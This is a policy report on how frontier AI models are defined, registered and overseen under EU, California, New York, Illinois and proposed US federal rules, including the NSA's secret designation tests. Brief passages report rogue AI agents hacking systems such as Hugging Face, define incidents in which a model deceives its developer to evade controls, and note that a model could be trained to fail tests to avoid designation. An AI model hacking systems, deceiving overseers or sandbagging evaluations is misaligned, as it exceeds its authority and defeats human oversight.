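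Accounts differ on how open the companies were. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI attack from a company blog post, as 高 reported. Commission officials said at the end of July that both companies had briefed them, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Virkkunen later said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission did not have the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and so can't report it.

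Neither investigation is about a missing notification, and nobody has publicly accused OpenAI or Anthropic of hiding a model from the Commission. The cases would therefore not directly test how the Commission deals with a company that fails to notify it.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the arrangement

The EU's rules make use of what a developer knows about its model before regulators do, but they don't leave the final decision to the developer. The company has to notify the Commission early and prove that any exception applies, and it can't keep a model out of the category by failing to notify. This is clearly better than the American food system, in which the regulator may never learn of an ingredient.

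However, the Commission can act alone only if it knows there is a model to act on. Online platforms must publish their user numbers, but the Commission has no comparable information about AI models. It has no public compute figures, no statements from companies that their models fall below the threshold and, apparently, no list of models. It can question the ten or so developers it already considers the most advanced, but that helps less with a newcomer or with a model that a known company keeps private.

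The AI Office also has to judge capability, which takes specialists. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Martino Lena argues that even full access to a company would not be enough, because developers still partly decide what "frontier" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena wants a public classification of these choices so that the Office can compare them across companies. The classification would be most useful for models below 10^25 FLOP, because a company's decision not to notify the Commission about them may depend entirely on which tests it chose.

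Designation is also optional, since the Commission "may" designate a model that a company failed to report. That lets it ignore harmless cases but leaves room for political pressure. Most leading developers are American, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The Commission would risk that accusation each time it overruled one of them.

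## Registration and reporting under California, New York and Illinois law

No official in California, New York or Illinois can reclassify a model that a company has classified wrongly. An attorney general who disagrees with the company has to persuade a court. In the EU, the European Commission can add a model to the strictest category if a company wrongly leaves it out. The three state laws follow the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so a company will usually classify a model the same way in all three states.

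### Working out whether the laws apply

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The company counts operations on whole numbers as well as floating-point ones, so it can't stay below the threshold by changing the type of arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) or other material changes the developer makes.

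Suppose a company called Birch uses 8 × 10^25 operations for its original training run, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 for fine-tuning. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, so Birch has a frontier model. If its engineers forgot the fine-tuning, they would get 9.5 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that it didn't.

The three laws don't mention training runs that a company abandons partway, or the computing power it uses to generate training data for one model with another, so whether these count is open to argument. Birch could leave both out in good faith while a competitor included them. A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer itself, because the definition depends on the computing power that the company has used or intends to use.

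The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 also covered a model if its developer had spent at least $5 million distilling it from a frontier model, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The final version dropped this rule and covers a distilled model only if its own training passes the compute threshold.

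The $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. A start-up with no sales can therefore count as large if a big company controls it, but the revenue of an investor without control is not included. A frontier developer with revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would become a large frontier developer in January 2028.

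New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A company based elsewhere can still be covered by it, according to a National Law Review guide for developers.

Smaller frontier developers also have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, but they risk little by ignoring these duties because all three laws reserve their main fines for large frontier developers. If Birch failed to report an incident in 2027, before it became a large frontier developer, it would break the law without risking one of those fines.

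### What a company must do if it decides it is not covered

None of the three states requires a company that concludes its models fall below the threshold to report that conclusion or keep the calculation behind it. The record-keeping duties cover documents that a frontier developer publishes in redacted form and, in Illinois, its audit reports.

National Law Review advises companies to write a "coverage memorandum" setting out their compute assumptions, their affiliates' revenue, their links to New York and any exceptions they rely on. The memorandum would contain most of what a below-threshold statement would need to include. But companies have no legal duty to write one, and it would stay in their files unless an investigator obtained it.

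Even companies that accept the label don't have to disclose their compute. The basic transparency report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions, along with the developer's website and a way to contact it. In New York a large frontier developer must also register, but its statement only has to give its names, addresses, main owners and contacts (New York State Senate (2026)). The statement doesn't have to list the company's models, so it wouldn't show whether a company had registered because of one model and left out another.

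New York could fix part of this without a new law. The office in charge can require more information on its registration form and make rules requiring further reports that help safety and transparency. It could ask every registered developer for the training compute of each of its large models, including those the developer considers too small to count as frontier models. Its power to demand the same from unregistered companies is less clear, because the law applies only to frontier models and their developers.

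A company that mistakenly decides its model is not a frontier model, and so fails to file a required report, is still breaking the law. The three laws excuse a false statement about risk if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time, but they have no such exception for a missing report. An honest mistake could reduce the fine, which depends on how serious the violation is.

### The California expert report

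The reasoning behind SB 53 comes largely from the 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report came out in June 2025 and did not support or oppose any bill, but the text of SB 53, which became law that September, includes praise for its "sound principles".

The report took a "trust but verify" approach. Drawing on the history of consumer products and energy, it recommended that governments use companies' expertise while setting up ways to check their safety claims independently. It found that AI companies had not settled on common standards of openness, and recommended that they publish more. It also called for whistleblower protections, outside evaluation, and a system for reporting harm that occurs after a model is released.

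Bommasani and colleagues considered thresholds imperfect but necessary, and wanted governments to be able to change both a threshold's value and what it measures. SB 53 follows this advice only partly. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but the legislature has to pass them.

SB 53 also took up the report's recommendations on publication, incident reports and whistleblowers, but it did much less on outside evaluation. A large frontier developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk and disclose how far they were involved with each new model, but it can choose who they are and what they see. SB 53 also does not provide the legal protection for outside evaluators that the report recommended.

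### What officials receive under each law

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, with a public list | Every year, with a public list |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
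| Summaries of risks from internal use | Quarterly, or on a reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Quarterly, unless the state agrees to another schedule | Quarterly, unless the state agrees to another schedule |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Whistleblower rules in the law itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

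#### California

Large frontier developers in California must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. Outsiders can use the published framework to hold a company to account, as the Midas Project did when it accused OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex. But the framework applies only to models that the developer acknowledges as frontier models.

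Developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law defines incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if someone is hurt or killed. A broader category covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An incident that hurts nobody and causes less damage than that counts only if the model deceived its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. So it is unclear whether a developer would have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

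Members of the public can report incidents too. A report about a model whose developer has never published a framework might lead officials to ask why. SB 53 encourages companies to report incidents involving models below the threshold, but doesn't require them to.

Transparency reports are due only at release, so the quarterly risk summaries are the state's main source of information about models that a company uses only internally. The summaries are confidential, so journalists and researchers can't compare them with what the company says in public.

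Employees are the most likely source of information about a model that a company has misclassified. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Failing to publish a report for a frontier model is a violation. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way otherwise. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and pass employees' reports to their directors every quarter.

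SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The data centre engineers and accountants who may know most about a model's training compute often won't qualify. The rules also bind only frontier developers. If an employee reported a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations and the true figure was 9 × 10^25, below the 10^26 threshold, the company might not be a frontier developer and the employee could lose this protection. SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for everyone else, which reduces both problems.

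The Department of Technology's first review of the definitions is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training begins that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether people outside the company can verify the result. The last criterion is unusual because it makes ease of checking a reason to change the definitions. The department could recommend a measure that data-centre operators can confirm from their own records. In SB 53, the legislature also acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may become dangerous enough to need another law.

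SB 53 gives officials no express power to inspect training logs or test a model. The Attorney General has broader investigative powers, and used a subpoena in the inquiry into OpenAI, but an investigator needs some reason to start investigating a company.

#### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed the final version in March 2026, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's law (Mondaq). The final law leaves out two requirements from the earlier text that would have given officials more to check with. Developers would have needed yearly independent audits and, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the earlier text, would have had to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them.

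New York's main addition is a registration requirement. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. It must also pay a share of the cost of running the system. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but a company missing from the list may have correctly concluded that the law doesn't apply to it.

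The registration portal opened in November 2026. The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use it, but the state does not appear to have announced any registrations. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would deal with companies that fail to register.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's financial regulator, runs New York's system. When Hochul signed the first version of the law, her office promised that DIGIT would "assess large frontier developers" (EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*). The law lets DIGIT review incident reports, make rules and publish a yearly report, but does not expressly let it inspect a company's records. DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, was appointed only in September 2026, although other staff at the regulator were already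 working on the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports starts when a developer has enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so the developer can't wait until its investigation ends. The quarterly summaries of internal risk are due within 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review.

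The state has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. It is funded by a $30 million gift and $25 million from the state university system (EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*). More than 80 scientists will contribute. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the centre can study only what companies make public, so it can't evaluate unreleased models.

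Even for a released model, the centre's tests could not show whether the RAISE Act applies, because they measure what the model can do, while the Act's coverage depends on training compute. But if an unregistered company's model did unexpectedly well, DIGIT would have good reason to ask the company for its compute figures.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. In September, however, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential portal (Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*). The invitation isn't limited to safety staff. On 17 November James announced a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and other AI laws (Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026)). The unit was still hiring lawyers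 later that month.

#### Illinois

Illinois has the only AI law in the United States that requires a third-party audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and any other material it reasonably needs. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary.

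The audit covers the duties to publish a framework, follow it and report on each new frontier model (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). An auditor could reasonably ask whether the developer has left out any models, and request the compute figures to check. But the law doesn't require this, and an auditor who accepted the developer's own list of frontier models might still comply with it. A company that believes it has no frontier models won't hire an auditor.

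Illinois also requires yearly registration and has whistleblower rules much like California's. Developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable form so that others can verify claims about models more easily. This will help people compare published results across companies, but the summaries don't have to include training compute.

### How large a fine would have to be

Suppose a company would save S by hiding a frontier model, the state has probability p of finding out, and the fine is F. The expected fine is pF, so if the company cares only about money, the fine deters it when pF is greater than S.

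Suppose a company saves $2 million in staff time, paperwork and legal advice by not declaring a frontier model. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so the company would come out $1 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. New York can also charge $1,000 a day for failing to register, but a full year of those charges would add only $365,000.

If the same company failed to publish a framework and also failed to publish transparency reports for three models, a court might count four violations, though the laws don't spell out how to count them. The company could then owe up to $4 million in California and up to $10 million in New York, where the maximum penalty is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

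| Maximum fine | Amount | Chance of discovery above which silence stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| New York, one violation | $1 million | None is high enough |
| California, four violations | $4 million | 50% |
| New York, four violations | $10 million | 20% |
| EU, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | About 0.33% |

These are the maximum fines, and a court or regulator may well impose less. The saving could also be much greater than $2 million if a company can release a product earlier by staying silent. But leading developers already publish safety frameworks, so registering and reporting may cost them little extra.

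The calculation also leaves out costs other than the fine. If a company would lose $50 million in contracts once customers learned it had hidden a model, its total loss after one violation in New York would be $51 million, and a roughly 4% chance of discovery would be enough to deter it. Reputation matters more to well-known developers with large corporate customers than to newcomers or companies whose customers don't care about the law.

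State attorneys general have often used general consumer protection laws against AI companies, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). Lawsuits under these laws can cost a company more than fines under the frontier laws, whose limits on fines don't apply to them. But such lawsuits usually follow some harm, so they give a company a stronger reason to make a dangerous model safe than to declare one it expects to cause no trouble.

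Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery. Suppose 50 employees know how large a training run was, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. That is enough to deter the company facing four violations in New York, but not in California. A company facing a single $1 million fine would not be deterred even if discovery were certain, because the fine is no larger than the saving.

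New York and Illinois could raise their maximum fines or tie them to turnover, as the EU does. They could also require any company that trains a model with close to 10^26 operations to sign a statement that the model is below the threshold, with a separate penalty for lying. To hide a model, a company would then have to make a false statement rather than just not report it, as it can now.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

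On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. The order created a Justice Department task force to bring lawsuits and threatened to withhold federal money from some states, but it doesn't have the force of an act of Congress (Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

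If Congress or the courts overrode the state laws without replacing them, the public registers, mandatory incident reports and Illinois audits would end. Companies could still publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but no state could fine them for breaking one. SB 53 already does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

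Each state can accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. New York would still receive a copy of every report. California might not, because it can accept federal rules that don't require reports to the state. Illinois would accept a federal system only if that system also required independent audits.

Congress could add checks as well as remove them. According to DLA Piper, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and supervise the organisations that audit large frontier developers. That would extend audits beyond Illinois, but only for companies that already count as large frontier developers.

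## The US executive order that lets the NSA designate models

Congress has not defined a frontier model in law, but Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets the federal government designate some models itself. The decision belongs to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The NSA uses classified tests to judge models by their hacking ability. Developers take part voluntarily, so the government still depends on them to submit their models.

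The order followed the April preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An early draft would reportedly have made government vetting compulsory. In a later draft, the government asked for 90 days of access, and in the final order it asks for up to 30. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes this as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

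### What section 3 says

Section 3 of the order required the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments to produce a set of tests and a framework for developers within 60 days (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026).

The tests are a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. The departments must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director. On a strict reading of that wording, the director chooses the threshold, but it is unclear who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. Lawyers writing about the order generally assume that the director does both.

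Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The developer and the government can also jointly choose which partners get early access. For example, a company that planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 September could give the government access from 2 August at the earliest, regardless of the planned public launch date.

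The order rules out using section 3 to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". However, it does not change the powers agencies already have under other laws, and it gives developers no rights they could enforce in court.

The threshold does not depend on training compute. The tests measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would qualify only if it was also good at hacking.

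### Why the NSA depends on developers

The order doesn't require a developer to report a training run, answer questions or hand anything over. The threshold is also secret, and hightechir points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a company can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, wrote that the framework is meant for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not for incremental new versions, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Suppose a company called Cedar decides that its new model is an incremental version. Cedar would break no rule by releasing the model without asking the NSA, or by using it only inside the company. In the first case, the NSA could test the public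 model and find that Cedar was wrong, but by then it would have lost the 30 days of early access that designation is meant to provide. In the second, the NSA might never hear of the model.

Developers have reasons to come forward. A company that takes part helps choose who gets early access to its model. According to a Council on Foreign Relations assessment cited by hightechir, American developers will probably join, if only to avoid stricter rules. Some developers also have separate testing agreements with the government, which give officials another way to see unreleased models.

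### What unnamed sources say about the framework

On 3 August the White House said that the framework had met its 1 August deadline, but it would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Most of what the public knows about the text comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Axios.

Sources briefed on White House meetings in early August told Axios' *Scoop* that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A closed model is one whose developer keeps its weights private. The sources said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. It would probably also exclude many companies with less advanced systems.

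Axios later quoted one source who summed up the definition as the government telling developers that they know when they are making a new frontier model: "you know what I mean".

If these accounts are right, the framework differs from the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities and makes no exception for open models. It also brings back much of the self-designation that the order seemed to replace. The NSA may have exact tests, but each developer uses its own idea of a frontier model to decide whether to approach the NSA. Relying on the developer's judgment should be enough for a model like GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability OpenAI announced before release. For a model like GPT-4.5, which was OpenAI's largest but not its most capable, an honest developer could decide either way.

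There are practical reasons to leave out open models. Officials can download and test an open model as soon as its developer publishes it, and a Chinese developer would be unlikely to submit one beforehand. But an American company could publish the weights of a very capable model without any review, and nobody can take back weights once people have downloaded them.

The same sources said that during the 30 days, only certain employees could use the model, which would be stored securely, with detailed logs of who had used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. The White House also encouraged companies to submit models close to public release instead of early versions. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what customers will receive, but it comes too late to catch problems during training or early internal use.

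Companies commented on a draft of the framework, but when the White House presented the final text in August, it did not let attendees scan or photograph it. Even the companies that have read the final text are therefore relying largely on memory.

### The restrictions of June 2026

While the departments were still writing the framework, the government restricted access to new models from two leading American developers.

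On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, and that the company responded by disabling access for everyone. The government did not publish the order, but Anthropic said the order cited "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to a company notice quoted by Willison (2026).

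By 25 June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. On 26 June, OpenAI announced a limited preview of the three GPT-5.6 models and confirmed that it was acting at the government's request. About 20 organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the White House cleared a wider launch in early July after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives.

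Neither restriction was a designation under the order, because the framework did not exist yet and the instructions came from the Commerce Department and the White House, not the NSA. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline, and any developer deciding whether to join the framework now knows that the government can do this.

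Critics on the left and right consider the system compulsory in practice. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer for the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation called it a de facto involuntary preapproval regime. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, although it accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

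### Objections to secret designation

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, thinks a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether that model will face review. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she also asks for public criteria for choosing trusted partners, since about 100 organisations had early access to models by August and nobody outside the process knew how the government had picked them. A secret threshold also makes the NSA's decisions hard to judge, because outsiders couldn't tell if the agency treated two equally capable models differently.

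The order gives a developer no way to appeal. De Mooy wants the government to explain its decision in writing, with only narrow redactions, and to let the developer challenge it before another authority. She would also let the developer release its model when the review period ends, unless the government cites a specific legal power to stop it. By comparison, a company designated by the European Commission can ask for a reassessment after six months.

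The secrecy also favours companies that have seen the text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The White House had previewed it for selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. This may matter little to a small company whose models are far behind the leaders. A company that is about to catch up has more to lose, because it could plan a launch without knowing that its rivals allow a month for government review.

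The most serious objection is that an administration could use designation to help its friends or punish its critics. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic has sued to overturn the label. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which the government secretly approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no public evidence that anything like this has happened. However, if Commerce had acted against Anthropic for political reasons, the public would have struggled to tell without being able to read the order.

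Some critics still want the government to be able to stop a release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic arbitrary but agreed with the company that officials should be able to block unsafe models.

### The case for secrecy

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the White House would not publish the framework. The White House declined to comment. The best argument for secrecy is that tests lose their value once developers know what is in them. A company could train its model on the questions to get a better score, or train it to fail them and avoid designation. Tests that use undisclosed flaws in real software would also help attackers if they leaked. Keeping the threshold secret also stops a developer from aiming just below it.

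Companies need some secrecy too, so the order makes access to their unreleased models subject to rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider threats.

The order's defenders also point to speed. The departments finished the framework in two months, while Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier models. Sacks argued that cutting the review from 90 days to 30 calendar days would let companies complete it alongside their other preparations without delaying a launch. However, the government's request delayed GPT-5.6's general release by about two weeks, although the framework was not finished at the time.

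These are good reasons to hide the test questions and much of what the government learns about a particular model, but weaker reasons to hide how long a review can last, who takes part in it or what a developer can do if it disagrees. De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified.

### Publishing the threshold but not the tests

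De Mooy's solution comes from export controls. For decades the US government has published the technical limits above which companies need permission to export a product, such as the key length of encryption software or the performance of computer hardware. Companies can work out whether the rules apply to them, while the government keeps its assessment methods classified. For AI, she suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, followed by classified tests. Developers would then know when to expect a review.

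Suppose the government asked developers to submit any model that was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or scored above 80% on a named public hacking benchmark. The models and figures below are invented.

| Model | Training compute | Public benchmark | Submit it? | Classified tests | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 60% | Yes | Below the threshold | No |
| B | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 85% | Yes | Above the threshold | Yes |
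| C | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 60% | No | Not run | No |

The developers of A and B would know that they should come forward, and the NSA would still decide which model was covered while keeping its tests secret. If B's developer stayed silent, anyone with access to the released model could rerun the public benchmark and ask why the developer had not come forward. However, A's developer would go through a review that turned out to be unnecessary.

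Unlike the length of an encryption key, B's score would depend on the test conditions, so the government would have to publish those too. C's score might also understate its danger, especially if its developer improves it after the screening. De Mooy would therefore combine the screen with checks for significant later changes and a power to update the criteria. A clear public threshold would let developers know when the government would like to hear from them, but contacting it would remain voluntary under the current order unless Congress made it a duty.

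### Developments up to December 2026

The White House does not appear to have published the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was secret. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers. The government has not publicly named any model as a covered frontier model.

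The administration has since added a second voluntary arrangement. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that six companies signed an accord with the White House on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, and that it creates no new regulatory requirements. On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), which gives the Forum a larger part in federal policy than it had in the summer. None of the announced milestones would determine which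 models the NSA's framework covers.

### Bills that would define covered models

The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go back to a public compute threshold. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office gives the same threshold as the three state laws and, like them, counts later fine-tuning toward it.

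| | Executive Order 14409 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Cyber capability, on classified tests | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Who applies it | The government, once a developer asks | The developer |
| Can the developer tell in advance? | No | Yes, by estimating its compute |
| Must the developer come forward? | No | Large developers must register |
| Can the developer challenge a restriction? | The order gives it no right to | Yes, at a hearing and then in court |

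The bill's larger duties apply to "large" developers, those that, with their affiliates, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They would have to publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an independent auditor every year. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with modest sales, which the states' $500 million revenue test would miss. Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need continuing assessment by a government-licensed organisation.

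The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let Commerce raise the compute threshold without a new law, but not lower it. Officials could therefore drop models that had become ordinary, but could not add a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. The NSA could designate such a model under the executive order if the model was good enough at hacking.

The penalties are much heavier than those under the state laws, at up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that saved $2 million by hiding a model could owe more than that by the third day of a single violation.

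The FRONTIER Act would also address several objections to the government's actions in June. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to give written reasons. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. The government might still try to use export controls on other grounds, such as keeping a technology out of foreign hands.

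Trahan is now rewriting the bill. The original would have stopped states from imposing their own new duties on reporting, audits and transparency about catastrophic risk. An outline she released on 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, but she has not published the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

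Other proposals use capability instead. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligent AI. Its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some of today's models arguably meet the second criterion, since OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, so which models the bill barred would depend heavily on who ran the tests and how many criteria a model had to meet. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the testing and verification of models.

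Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November and take over in January 2027, but Trump can still veto their bills. Crowell & Moring expect the new majorities to press for legislation on frontier models but consider its scope and timing uncertain.

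## Checking a company's declared training compute

The FRONTIER Act would rely on developers to calculate their own training compute, as the EU's AI Act and the three state laws already do. Anyone with either two facts about the model or four facts about the hardware can repeat the calculation, but those facts are hard to get from anyone other than the developer.

### Estimating compute from the model

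Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the training software runs the model forwards to make a prediction, then backwards to work out how to adjust its parameters. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the European Commission's research centre. This gives a simple formula:

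training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the American one of 10^26.

The formula counts only active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. For the same amount of training data, it therefore gives the same result for a trillion-parameter model that uses 200 billion per token as for a 200-billion-parameter model that uses all of them. The formula also ignores some of the extra computation that long texts require, but this usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

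### Estimating compute from the hardware

The other method ignores the model and adds up what the chips did:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

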